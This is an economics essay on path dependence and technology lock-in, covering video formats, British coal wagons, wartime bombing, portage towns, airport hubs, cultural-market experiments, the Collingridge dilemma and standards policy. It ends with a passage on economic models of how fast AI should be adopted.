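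Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, whose 1992 study Puffert summarises, found that VHS already had a strong lead when the film rental market emerged. Rental therefore does not explain that lead, though it helps to explain why Sony later abandoned Betamax instead of keeping it as a minority format. They attribute the lead to JVC's decisions to share its format with major competitors and to choose playing time over a compact cassette, and to the VHS group's decision to build factories quickly. Manufacturers and distributors then backed VHS because they saw others doing so.

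Rosenbloom told Puffert that the companies expected a single winner largely because they foresaw a market for recorded films. That fits poorly with David's statement that neither format's promoters anticipated how important such films would be. Both could be right if distributors foresaw the market before the promoters did, but Rosenbloom's private recollection is weak evidence.

Liebowitz and Margolis treat the firms' deliberate strategies as an alternative explanation to path dependence, but Puffert thinks the two worked together. Sony chose a small cassette before it knew what buyers wanted, and growing support for VHS then made the consequences of that choice hard to reverse. Betamax could record for five hours by the early 1980s, long enough for any football game, but it did not recover. In Puffert's account, a temporary shortage of recording time had a lasting effect. Liebowitz later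 replied that the larger cassette was a permanent advantage, because it gave a better picture at any playing time. In that case, VHS might have won even if Sony had offered longer recordings from the start.

### Britain's coal wagons

Britain's small railway wagons are a much less famous case, but the strongest candidate for an avoidable error. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked these "silly little bobtailed" wagons as a legacy that held back modernisation. Collieries and other private firms owned many of the coal wagons, and the railways had to haul them. According to Puffert, the historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%, and that the investment would have earned a social return, counting gains and costs to everyone, of about 24%. Yet the small wagons remained until the government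 nationalised the railways and mines after the Second World War.

Scott (2001), in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"*, blames scattered ownership and the need for wagons to fit the rest of the system. A railway would have saved little until it had replaced a large share of the old wagons. Rules from the previous century also protected wagon owners by requiring railways to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation.

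An invented example shows why this mattered. Suppose a new fleet costs 100 and saves 24 a year, a return of 24%. If the railway must also pay 200 to the owners of the old wagons, it earns 24 on an outlay of 300, or 8%, and it will keep the old wagons if it can earn more than that elsewhere. The return to the country is still 24%, because the 200 moves between groups and uses up no steel or labour.

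*Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain* (Van Vleck 1997) defended the small wagons, arguing that they saved money beyond the railway by replacing costly delivery by road. Scott replied that few customers benefited from such small loads. Puffert attributes Van Vleck's lower estimate of the possible savings largely to the assumption that ownership and regulation would stay the same, which leaves out much of what Scott wanted to change.

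The North Eastern Railway was one of the few railways that supplied their own coal wagons, and from the early twentieth century it built 20-ton wagons that emptied through the bottom, according to *Background factors* on the railway-history site SteamIndex. Larger wagons were therefore practical in Britain when one company controlled them. This supports Scott's emphasis on ownership, although the company may have had other advantages, such as easier access to ports.

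Scott (2006), in *Path dependence, fragmented property rights and the slow diffusion*, found a similar obstacle in coal mining. Many private landowners held the rights to the coal, which prevented mines from concentrating their workings and installing the faster haulage systems that European producers used.

Puffert writes that a remedy followed quickly once the government changed the ownership of the wagons. Nationalisation did remove the ownership problem, but other records suggest a slower recovery. *Post Nationalisation Wagon Development* recounts that British Railways inherited about half a million formerly private mineral wagons, and that shortages of steel and other materials forced it to keep many old ones in use until 1957. The new wagons were not especially modern either. Hansard (1947), the parliamentary record, shows that the ministry had just ordered 50,000 flat-bottomed wagons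 that carried only 16 tons each when a member of parliament asked the transport minister to stop ordering such wagons and buy hoppers like the American ones. British Railways was still building 16-ton wagons in 1955 and phased them out only by the 1970s, according to the Science Museum Group's *16-ton mineral wagon*.

The wagons appear to meet the third-degree test, since people knew of a better system and the country could have gained by adopting it. Puffert is more cautious, because Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the rules and property rights. Scott (1999) also concluded, in *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons*, that the high sunk costs of existing wagons and infrastructure outweighed the savings. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a 24% social return unless it covers only the railways' own costs and savings. Even so, the case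 counts against the idea that private firms will normally find a way to capture a large gain, because the railways had good reason to want the savings but the law gave much of the bargaining power to others.

### What the classification leaves out

David replied that Liebowitz and Margolis had defined third-degree path dependence so narrowly that almost nothing could qualify. It requires people to stay in a bad situation even though the gains from leaving would exceed all the costs of switching. Rational people would leave, so finding few examples is weak evidence of how well markets choose in the first place.

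He also objected to treating the cost of switching as if it had existed from the start. Suppose a standard will cost its users 100 over its remaining life. If they can replace it for 90, they should switch, and they will have lost 90 compared with starting on the better standard. If replacing it costs 110, they should stay, and they will lose 100. Liebowitz and Margolis would find no present error in the second case, even though the loss is larger. They could call the original choice a third-degree error only if someone had known better at the time.

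David pointed out that Williamson's idea of a remedy included government action as well as private arrangements. A public remedy may be feasible where a private one is impossible, though its costs may still exceed its benefits. In the case of the coal wagons, for example, only the state could change both the rules and the ownership of the whole fleet.

Enormous errors may also be hard to find because people usually start repairing a bad system before its costs become enormous. David's example is the work on old software that might have failed at the start of 2000. Economists count such work as productive investment, although some of it was a delayed cost of earlier decisions. Someone looking for one disastrous standard can overlook the money spent on making a mediocre one tolerable.

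Puffert's main reply is that foresight is normally imperfect when a technology is new. Early railway builders often served local traffic and did not foresee how important long-distance connections would become, so neighbouring regions adopted different gauges. Spain's gauge still differs from France's, and an estimated cost of $5 billion has deterred conversion. Puffert does not blame market failure for such differences. The losses are second-degree, meaning that nobody was at fault, but they are real and can still be large.

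The three degrees also leave out who gains and who loses. If buyers would have been equally happy with either video format, the outcome was first-degree, but it still mattered greatly to Sony and JVC. Distribution can affect efficiency too. The dispute over the wagon owners' claim to compensation was partly about who should pay, and it delayed an improvement that would have raised total income.

Liebowitz and Margolis fairly object that a critic can always suppose an abandoned technology would have flourished with a century of investment, and nobody can test the claim. Their example is electric cars, which might have had far better batteries if manufacturers had built them continuously since 1900. It is reasonable to ask anyone proposing a policy to show that a better alternative was available. That test helps decide whether to intervene, but it doesn't measure how much history matters, because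 history can have large effects that no intervention could have improved.

### When someone could have known

This dispute limits what we can conclude about timing from famous cases of lock-in. If somebody knows early that the market is settling on the worse option, acting then can prevent the loss and avoid the later cost of switching. The owner of the better option may act without help. Governments have a stronger case for stepping in when nobody owns the better option, or when the people who would have to pay cannot collect enough of the gain. With the coal wagons, early action could have meant changing the rules before the private fleet grew so large. But those rules were sensible when lawmakers wrote them, and private ownership had originally suited both the railways and the collieries.

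Ignorance that research could have reduced is harder to classify, and Liebowitz and Margolis do so inconsistently. They discuss a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which buyers try technologies of unknown quality and may abandon the better one too soon. They call this a third-degree problem because a central planner could pay for more trials. Elsewhere they classify a lack of knowledge that people could have obtained as second-degree. The difference matters because a cheap trial may be worth running early even when nobody yet knows which technology to support.

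In a true second-degree error, no one has a reason to push for either option early, because someone who intervenes is as likely to choose the wrong one as the right one. The Remington engineers who finished the QWERTY layout in 1873 did not know that people would one day touch-type, and an adviser would have had no better grounds for asking them to design for it.

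## Whether temporary events leave permanent marks: natural and laboratory experiments

Nobody can rerun the 1890s to see whether steam cars would have won if they had had more customers, so economists have looked for better evidence in places that went through a large but temporary event. If the effect remains long after the event has ended, early events matter, but if the place returns to its old course, their influence fades.

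Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, reduced the test to one number. They modeled the logarithm of a city's share of the national population as a fixed value, set by the city's lasting advantages, plus a disturbance, and defined ρ as the fraction of the disturbance that survives a given period. A city that loses a fifth of its share can expect never to regain it if ρ is 1, and to regain all of it within the period if ρ is 0.

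A low ρ does not rule out lock-in, because a market locked in to one standard also returns to it after a small disturbance. The return shows that the old state was stable, but not whether it was the only possible stable state or one of several, reached by historical accident.

### Bombed places that recovered

Davis and Weinstein applied the test to 303 Japanese cities after the Second World War. The American raids were brief, with the heaviest in the last five months of the war, and they damaged cities very unevenly. Sapporo was largely out of range, and Nagasaki was hit by the second atomic bomb because cloud hid the intended target. Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings per person to isolate the effect of bombing on each city's population between 1940 and 1947, then compared that effect with the city's growth afterwards.

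By 1960 the typical city had regained its entire loss. But after allowing for each city's prewar growth rate, Davis and Weinstein estimated that the typical city had recovered about three-quarters of its loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

One objection is that the cities recovered only because residents returned home. In the cities with casualties, an average of only 1% of residents died, and most of the population loss was people whose houses had been destroyed. But the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, and both cities returned to their pre-war growth trends, Hiroshima a little more slowly. Government money explains little of the recovery, accounting for less than one percentage point of the 55 to 96% growth in the four most heavily damaged cities.

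Davis and Weinstein concluded that natural advantages, such as a coast or a plain, largely determine which regions are crowded, while increasing returns affect how crowded they become. The ranking of Japan's regions by population density in 1600 already resembled that of 1998, with a correlation of 0.83, even though the country industrialised in between. They acknowledge that increasing returns could also produce this stability, because an early lead can help a region at each later stage of development.

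Even the recovery from bombing could partly depend on history. Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007) point out in *History and Industry Location* that roads, some buildings and property rights survived the raids. These gave people reason to expect that others would rebuild in the same place.

Lasting damage seemed more likely in Vietnam, which was much poorer and more rural. Some economists believe that war can leave a region too poor to save and invest, so that it never catches up. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) looked for such traps in 584 districts, a tenth of which had received about 70% of the bombs and other munitions. Since American commanders might have chosen districts that were already poor, the paper also used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, which American and Soviet negotiators had settled on in 1954 as the border between North and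 South Vietnam. The heaviest bombing fell near that line.

By this method, bombing of average intensity raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points relative to no bombing, when the national rate was 41%. The margin of error ran from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in 1992–93, but their consumption grew faster over the next decade, and by 2002 they looked much like the rest. Miguel and Roland later discovered that they had placed districts about two degrees too far north. Their *Corrigendum* (2023) reports that fixing the error changed the estimates only modestly.

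Miguel and Roland think that state investment contributed to Vietnam's recovery. In 1985 the more heavily bombed half of the provinces received 50% more of it per person than the other half. If they are right, the study partly measures a successful late correction. They also found high poverty in Quang Tri, the most heavily bombed province, and suggest that extreme destruction may have lasting effects. Their comparison between districts cannot measure how much the war harmed Vietnam as a whole.

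Redding and colleagues cite one study that found that West German cities recovered quickly from wartime bombing, and two others that found some permanent change in where people lived. *Apocalypse Laos* (Riaño and Valencia, 2021) describes a devastating legacy of the bombing of Laos between 1964 and 1975. Laos is harder to interpret because unexploded bombs can injure people and keep farmers off their land for decades, so persistent poverty there may reflect a continuing danger as well as a past event. Riaño and Valencia see no consensus on the long-term economic effects of conflict.

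### Towns that outlived their purpose

*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) studies an advantage that disappeared, rather than a shock that ended. Portage means carrying a boat or its cargo overland around an obstacle. In colonial Virginia, ocean-going ships could sail up the James River only as far as its falls, so inland tobacco growers brought their crop down there in smaller boats. Merchants and bankers settled at the falls, and the place became Richmond. During the nineteenth century, canals, locks and railways removed the need to stop at such falls.

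Many of these sites lie along the fall line, where rivers of the American South and Mid-Atlantic drop from higher ground to the coastal plain. Bleakley and Lin compared places near where rivers cross this line with other places in the same 53 river basins. They counted every crossing as a possible portage, whether or not records show traders used it. A list of known trading towns would have left out the ones that failed and vanished.

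In 2000, census tracts (small areas used for counting population) within 15 miles of a crossing had about three times the population density otherwise expected. The ratio was about 2.5 for whole counties, and satellite images showed night lights about 1.7 times as bright. These ratios are calculated from estimates of 1.11, 0.91 and 0.50, which are differences in natural logarithms.

Further evidence links the effect to trade. A crossing with a 10% larger river basin upstream, and so probably more farmers who once needed to ship goods, had about 4% higher density. Where the basin was very small, there was almost no effect. The Mississippi is too large to form rapids where it crosses the fall line, and no city grew there.

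The portage towns did not shrink when portage ended. Between 1880 and 1930, the average share of a river's water-transport jobs in its fall-line county fell from 13.1% to 2.6%. Yet the portage sites' density advantage was about 1.6 times as large in 1950–2000 as in 1790–1870. From about 1930, the sites grew at the same rate as other places of similar density.

Bleakley and Lin found no single old investment that could explain why people stayed at the portage sites. Portage towns did not have an unusual amount of old housing, for example, and water power accounted for little of the effect. Bleakley and Lin favour an explanation based on coordination. People and firms benefit from being near one another but may not care much which of several similar sites they share, so they choose the one that already has a town.

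### The airport that did not move back

Redding and colleagues studied Berlin, which before the Second World War was Germany's main air hub, the airport where many routes meet and passengers change planes. Berlin lost this position to another city after Germany was divided. West Berlin was then an enclave about 200 kilometres inside East Germany, cut off from its surroundings, and planes could reach it only through a few air corridors. Reunification in 1990 removed these handicaps and restored much of what had made the city attractive.

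"History and Industry Location: Evidence from German Airports" covers Germany's ten main airports from 1927 to 1938 and from 1950 to 2002. In 1937 Berlin had 30.8% of passenger traffic and Frankfurt 9.5%. In 1988 Berlin had 8.4% of West German traffic and Frankfurt 36.5%. After reunification Berlin's share fell slightly and Frankfurt's rose slightly. The twelve years from reunification to 2002 are a short period, but Frankfurt had overtaken Berlin by 1960, eleven years after the two German states were founded, so a return at a similar speed should have been visible by 2002.

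The study found little evidence that Frankfurt kept the hub because it had become the better location. Berlin and Frankfurt hardly differ in their distances to the rest of the world. In 2002 about 5.1 million departing passengers began their air journey at Berlin after travelling less than 50 kilometres to the airport, compared with 4.6 million at Frankfurt. Frankfurt's total of nearly 24 million came largely from people who changed planes there or travelled from further away, partly because it was the hub.

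Moving the hub would also have been expensive. The study estimated that a change of 2.5 million passengers a year would be worth about €0.86 billion over the long run, assuming a profit of €10 per passenger and a 3% discount rate. Berlin's planned terminals, which had at most a third of the capacity needed to replace Frankfurt, were expected to cost about €2 billion. In the 15 other European countries the study examined, the largest airport of 1937 was still the largest in 2002.

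### When a temporary shock has a permanent effect

The model that Redding and colleagues built for airports helps reconcile these findings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hub is worth 10 in Berlin and 9 in Frankfurt, and that building a new one costs 3. If a temporary shock lowers Berlin's value by 3, Frankfurt is better by 2, which is less than the cost of moving, so the hub stays in Berlin. If the shock lowers it by 5, Frankfurt is better by 4 and the airline moves the hub. Once Berlin recovers, moving back would gain only 1 and still cost 3, so the hub stays in Frankfurt.

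Now suppose that Berlin is normally worth 13. If a very large shock drives the hub to Frankfurt, moving back later gains 4 and costs 3, so the hub returns. A temporary event therefore has a permanent effect only if it is large enough to cause a move and the normal difference between the options is smaller than the cost of moving back. A higher moving cost makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier.

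Two things may explain why the bombing of Japan did not leave permanent marks. It was enormously destructive but short, and it left intact the coasts and plains that had made some places attractive. Bleakley and Lin suggest that natural advantages vary more within Japan than within the flat areas of the United States that they studied, where many sites along a river would have served equally well. There, people had little reason to leave an established town even after its original purpose was gone.

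Expectations differed as well. Germany's division lasted more than forty years, and in opinion polls from the 1980s fewer than 10% of West Germans expected reunification in their lifetime, so airlines had good reason to invest elsewhere. Japanese residents and firms, by contrast, could see that the raids had ended and could expect their neighbours to come back.

These conditions also limit the value of an early push. In the airport model, the continuing loss from having the hub in the wrong city can't exceed the cost of moving it, because otherwise the airline would move it. Early events therefore last longest when the options are nearly equal in value, and choosing the better one then gains the least. The limit is weaker for a technology with many separate users, because switching alone may benefit none of them even when switching together would be worth the cost.

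### Markets that can start again

Researchers can run a laboratory market repeatedly from the same starting point, which natural experiments do not allow. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 participants download unfamiliar songs from a website. Some saw no information about other people's choices. Others joined one of several parallel "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. All the worlds offered the same songs, so differences in a song's success between them could not come from its quality.

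Showing people the earlier choices made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, because the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects grew with stronger social influence. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. As in Arthur's model, both chance and people's own preferences affected the result.

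The experiment involved social influence but no obvious network effect. A song's popularity may suggest that it is worth hearing, but the song doesn't become more useful when a stranger downloads it. People who choose a communications platform have a stronger reason to follow others, so they might become locked in more easily.

The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether a temporary advantage lasts by giving an inferior platform a head start. In a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), they report that participants never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty rounds of competition between platforms. HKUST (2010), Hossain's university, presented the result as evidence that the market always goes to the superior platform. The experiment avoids the main dispute about QWERTY, because the researchers set the payoffs and so knew which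 platform was worse.

But the conclusion was too broad. Heggedal and Helland (2012) first reproduced the result almost perfectly. When they then raised some of the payoffs for failing to coordinate, participants no longer reliably moved to the better platform. The change did not affect which platform was best if everyone used it, which was safer for someone unsure what others would do, or the minimum payoff a player could guarantee.

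Together, the platform experiments show that an early lead need not lock in people who can recognise a better option and expect others to choose it. They also show that whether people can coordinate may depend on details that seem unimportant. Outside the laboratory, users often disagree about which option is better and have already spent time or money learning one of them, which makes it harder to switch together.

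### Accidents and deliberate steering

The field studies measure what remained after accidents, wars and obsolete trade routes, not how often people succeed when they try to steer an outcome. The traders who stopped at the falls of the James were not trying to found a large modern city, and the move of Germany's airport hub was an unintended result of the country's division.

One decision in Frankfurt's rise looks like a small early intervention. Before the war, Frankfurt, Munich, Hamburg and Cologne each had about 10% of German air traffic. Redding and colleagues think Frankfurt most likely pulled ahead because the American military chose it in 1948 as the European terminal for its air transport service. Frankfurt then became the main airport for the Berlin airlift and gained a second runway. The choice probably had such a large effect because Berlin was losing its role as the hub and no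 other city had taken over. But the military wanted a base for its own flights, so the case is weak evidence on whether a planner who wanted a civilian hub would have recognised the opportunity.

Studies of this kind also start from events large enough for historians to notice. Estimating how often attempts to steer technology succeed would require counting the subsidies and campaigns that changed nothing, which leave much less evidence.

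A second music experiment, with 12,207 participants in all, comes closer to deliberate steering. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the true popularity ranking, presenting the least popular songs as the most popular. For most songs the false ranking became true over time, because people downloaded what they believed others had liked. But the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall than when the ranking was accurate.

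## Acting early with little knowledge or late with little power

Salganik and Watts could make an unpopular song popular because they controlled the rankings and already knew which songs people liked. Someone who wants to steer a new technology rarely has that much control and knowledge at the same time. As a technology gains users, control tends to fall and knowledge tends to grow, so the case for acting early depends on how fast each changes.

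### The argument for acting early

The argument for intervening early has four premises, each of which can fail: influence over a technology falls as adoption grows, someone can tell early which option is better, the effect of an early push lasts, and a late correction costs more.

Models of increasing returns only partly support the premise that influence declines over time. In Arthur's model of a market with two kinds of adopter, an extra adopter has the same effect early or late, until one option is far enough ahead to take over. Political influence can even grow with adoption. To restrict a product, a government needs a legal basis, officials who understand the product and voters who want action, and visible harm helps to produce all three.

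The premise about knowledge is the weakest. According to David, most pioneers of a technology, like Remington's engineers, failed to foresee what others would build around their work. Thomas Edison did not expect anyone to invent an economical converter that would let direct-current power stations serve distant customers through alternating-current networks. The engineers who hurried to produce IBM's personal computer did not worry about how much memory people would need to run a word processor, a spreadsheet and a modem at once.

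An early push lasts only if users keep the favoured option going after the support ends. *Standards battles and public policy*, by Cabral and Kretschmer, describes two American cases. The Department of Agriculture sponsored integrated pest management, which relies less on routine spraying, for a limited period. Farmers have little reason to use a different method from their neighbours, so the method stayed in use after the sponsorship ended. The economists Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby judged this the best outcome available. The Air Force, by contrast, ordered about sixty military aircraft based on McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 airliner when most observers expected Boeing to win the contract, but the orders only prolonged the DC-10 programme for a while.

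Late correction usually costs more than early steering, as in the subsidy example, where the bill rose sevenfold. But early steering costs money every time, even when the market would have chosen well without it, while late correction is needed only if the market has gone wrong.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known statement of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his argument that avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires knowing that the technology has or will have them and being able to change it. Early on, people can change the technology but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

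Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life. Decades later the effects were plain, but cars were very hard to change. Collingridge called this resistance to change "entrenchment" and, much as David did for QWERTY, traced it to the other technologies that come to depend on the established one.

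Collingridge thought that people choosing a new technology decide under ignorance, unable to list everything that might happen, let alone give each outcome a probability. He therefore did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, and recommended choosing technologies that will stay easy to correct. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and can undo it at low cost before it does much damage.

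For example, a hypothetical city that needs electricity could build one large power station, which costs 1,000 and takes years to build, or twenty small units, which supply the same amount and cost 60 each, or 1,200 in all. The city can build the small units one at a time, so if demand turns out to be only half the forecast, it can stop after ten and spend 600 instead of 1,000. Choosing the small units therefore costs the city 200 more if the forecast is right, but saves it 400 if demand is half the forecast.

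Collingridge looked for signs that a technology would be hard to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list several, including long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, high-rise housing built from prefabricated systems, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. Where nobody knows what a correction would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they have to abandon them.

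He also warned that mistakes can be hard to detect. Energy planners who fear shortages forecast high demand and build enough plant to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, and the forecast appears to have been right. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". Experts can also conceal errors. Genus and Stirling mention Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure. Learning a technology's effects therefore takes independent investigation as well as time, and Collingridge wanted public scrutiny to continue long after a technology had become established.

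Croy's main objection is that the remedy requires the foresight that Collingridge said was impossible. Flexibility costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to buy. In the power station example, the small units are the better choice only if the chance of low demand is greater than one in three. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it. Croy also points out that every decision closes some options and opens others, so the number of good options left open matters more than the total number.

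Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting how it will interact with its surroundings. That seems right, but deciding whether flexibility is worth what is given up for it does seem to require a fairly modest prediction. The city needs to know only that demand forecasts are often badly wrong, which it could learn from other cities' records. Genus and Stirling similarly write that knowledge about a class of similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes with a new technology.

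How little people know early on also varies. Croy notes that the effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908. When people know very little, he recommends developing several different options and making sure that some of them are easy to correct. This rule is weaker and more practical than requiring every technology to be easy to correct.

Other critics, whom Genus and Stirling review, think that dividing a technology's development into early and late overlooks the period in between, when designers and users are still working out what the technology is for. Collingridge wanted the groups that a technology affects to share power over it, each with a veto, but he did not explain how to identify those groups in advance or how they could resist more powerful interests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review,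 attributes the dilemma to the normal order of events, in which effects become evident only as people deploy a technology and build it into their lives. Tests before release can reveal some harms earlier.

### Narrow windows, blind giants and angry orphans

David's 1986 working paper *Narrow Windows, Blind Giants, and Angry Orphans* describes a similar dilemma in standards policy. The narrow window is the period when a modest intervention can still change which standard wins, and it may be very short where adoption is fast. Governments are blind giants because they have the most power during this window, when they know least about which standard deserves support. The angry orphans are people left with equipment that suppliers stopped supporting after its standard lost. They have good reason to resist the choice or demand compensation, and a government that waits until both standards have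 many users will create more of them.

David's advice to delay the market's commitment is meant to give policymakers time to learn more while they can still influence the outcome. Cabral and Kretschmer tested this advice with a version of Arthur's model in which one of two standards suits a majority of people, but the policymaker does not know which. The policymaker can intervene once, by making the next few adopters take a particular standard. A government might do this with subsidies or by buying the standard for its own use.

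The best policy depends on whose welfare counts. A very impatient policymaker, who cares about current users, should support the leading standard at once, because each new user of that standard benefits the most people. A very patient one, who cares about future users, should support the lagging standard with enough adoptions to halve the leader's advantage. The policymaker should not erase the lead, because the leader is more likely to be the better standard, but reducing it gives the market more time to correct itself if the worse standard got ahead early.

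Their formulas also give the best time to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 52% of people prefer the better standard and that a lead of 21 adoptions locks the market in. Without intervention, the better standard wins 84% of the time. If the policymaker waits until one standard leads by ten and then gives five adoptions to the one behind, the better standard wins 86% of the time. If the policymaker waits until the lead is 20, the better standard wins 88% of the time with five adoptions and 89% with ten, the best number at that point. A patient policymaker who can act only once should therefore wait until the market is about to lock in.

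This is nearly the opposite of the usual advice, and it depends on knowing where the point of no return is. After that point, each new customer raises by one the number of forced adoptions needed to reopen the market. The result also assumes that waiting does no harm, but in a real market, people who adopt while the contest continues may be left with two small networks instead of one large one.

How patient a policymaker should be depends partly on how long the technology will last. Cabral and Kretschmer contrast colour television in the 1950s, which was likely to serve many future viewers, with digital audio tape, which had a short expected life because storage devices were improving quickly. A policymaker has little reason to sacrifice present users for future ones if the standard will soon be obsolete.

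The European Commission mandated a standard for second-generation mobile networks very early, while the American regulator let the market decide. Mobile phones spread faster in Europe at roughly similar prices, and Europeans could more easily use their phones outside their own provider's area. These differences became less important as the technology matured. The competing third-generation standards were both based on CDMA, the technology that had survived competition in the United States.

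Cabral and Kretschmer infer that either one government made a mistake or the two gave different weight to early users. The comparison also suggests that having two policies at once was useful. Europeans got a working network sooner, and they could draw on lessons from the American market when the next generation of networks arrived. Those lessons would have been harder to learn if both governments had mandated the same standard at the start.

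### What waiting is worth

Economists have a more general way to value delay. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. An owner who preserves the area can still develop it after learning that development would be worth more, but development cannot be undone. Preservation therefore has an extra benefit, now usually called option value, which comes from keeping the choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher showed that this benefit exists even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

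Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their simplest example, a firm can spend 1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either 300 or 100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth 2,200 today, so investing now yields an expected profit of 600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit is 773. Investing now passes the ordinary test of a positive expected profit, but waiting is worth 173 more because the firm avoids building a factory that would lose money if the price fell.

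Waiting helps only because the firm learns the price. If the firm still did not know the price after a year, waiting would reduce its expected profit from 600 to about 545. David applies the same reasoning to technology policy, arguing that the more interlocking parts make a commitment irreversible, the more it is worth spending to become better informed before making it.

Option value can favor acting early as well as waiting. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), Pindyck pointed out that both the cost of a policy and the damage it is meant to prevent can be irreversible. A rule that makes power companies install filters commits them to a cost they cannot recover if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But if the pollution stays in the environment for centuries and proves harmful, nobody can undo the damage caused by delay, which is a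 reason to act now. It is impossible to tell from theory alone which reason is stronger.

Banning a new technology may cause engineers to leave the field and firms to close, and lifting the ban will not bring them back immediately. Unrestricted use may create habits and dependent businesses that are just as hard to undo. Anyone who argues for keeping options open therefore has to say which options they mean and what harm losing them would do.

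### How good the early judgement has to be

A small calculation combines these considerations. One of two options is worth 100 more than the other, and the market, if left alone, settles on the better one half the time. Early steering costs e and leads to the better option with probability p. If the worse option wins, people can switch later at a cost c of at most 100.

Leaving the market alone has an expected cost of 0.5c, because half the time people will have to pay for a correction. Early steering costs e for certain and then (1 − p)c on average, because the steering may also pick the wrong option. It is the cheaper policy when

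e + (1 − p)c < 0.5c, which is the same as p > 0.5 + e/c.

Suppose steering costs 10 and the market, left alone, needs a late correction half the time. A wrong early judgement also needs a late correction. If a correction costs 20, waiting costs 10 on average, so steering only breaks even with perfect foresight. If a correction costs 40, steering is cheaper when the early judgement is right more than 75% of the time. If a correction costs 100, the judgement only has to be right more than 60% of the time.

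The condition does not include the benefit of the better option, 100. If people can correct a wrong choice promptly, they lose the cost of correcting it, not the whole difference between the options. So a technology's importance is not by itself a reason to steer it early. If a correction costs more than 100, people will keep the worse option and lose 100, so the required accuracy never falls below 60% in this example.

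The required accuracy depends heavily on the assumptions. If people lose another 40 by living with the worse option before they correct it, the loss from a wrong choice rises from 40 to 80, and the required accuracy falls from 75% to 62.5%. But officials who have publicly backed an option may be slow to abandon it. If that raises the loss from their mistakes from 40 to 60, while the loss from the market's mistakes stays at 40, they have to be right more than 83% of the time.

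The market may also do better than a coin toss. If the better option wins without intervention with probability q, an early choice has to be right with probability greater than q + e/c. In the invented standards contest, the better standard won 84% of the time without help. Even with corrections costing 100, someone choosing at the start would have to be right more than 94% of the time, compared with 60% when the market is no better than chance.

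The same arithmetic gives the value of research. Suppose the market is again no better than chance, and a trial would raise the accuracy of early steering from 50% to 80%. If a late correction costs 100, steering after the trial costs 30 on average, compared with 50 for leaving the market alone, so the trial is worth up to 20. If a correction costs 40, the trial is worth only up to 2. Expensive corrections are a stronger reason to investigate early than to choose early, because steering with 50% accuracy isn't worthwhile at any correction cost.

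### Two models of AI adoption

In 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Economists have since modelled whether such delays make sense. They disagree because they make different assumptions about how people learn of harms and whether people can stop using a technology that proves harmful.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled many industries deciding whether to adopt a technology that raises productivity but may also do damage through misuse. Society learns about the risk over time. In the model, adoption is best done gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Unregulated firms adopt inefficiently because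 they don't bear all the damage they cause. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises the advice as slower deployment, supported by a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that this conclusion depends on how the learning happens. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, information arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which only use reveals harms, and more use reveals them sooner.

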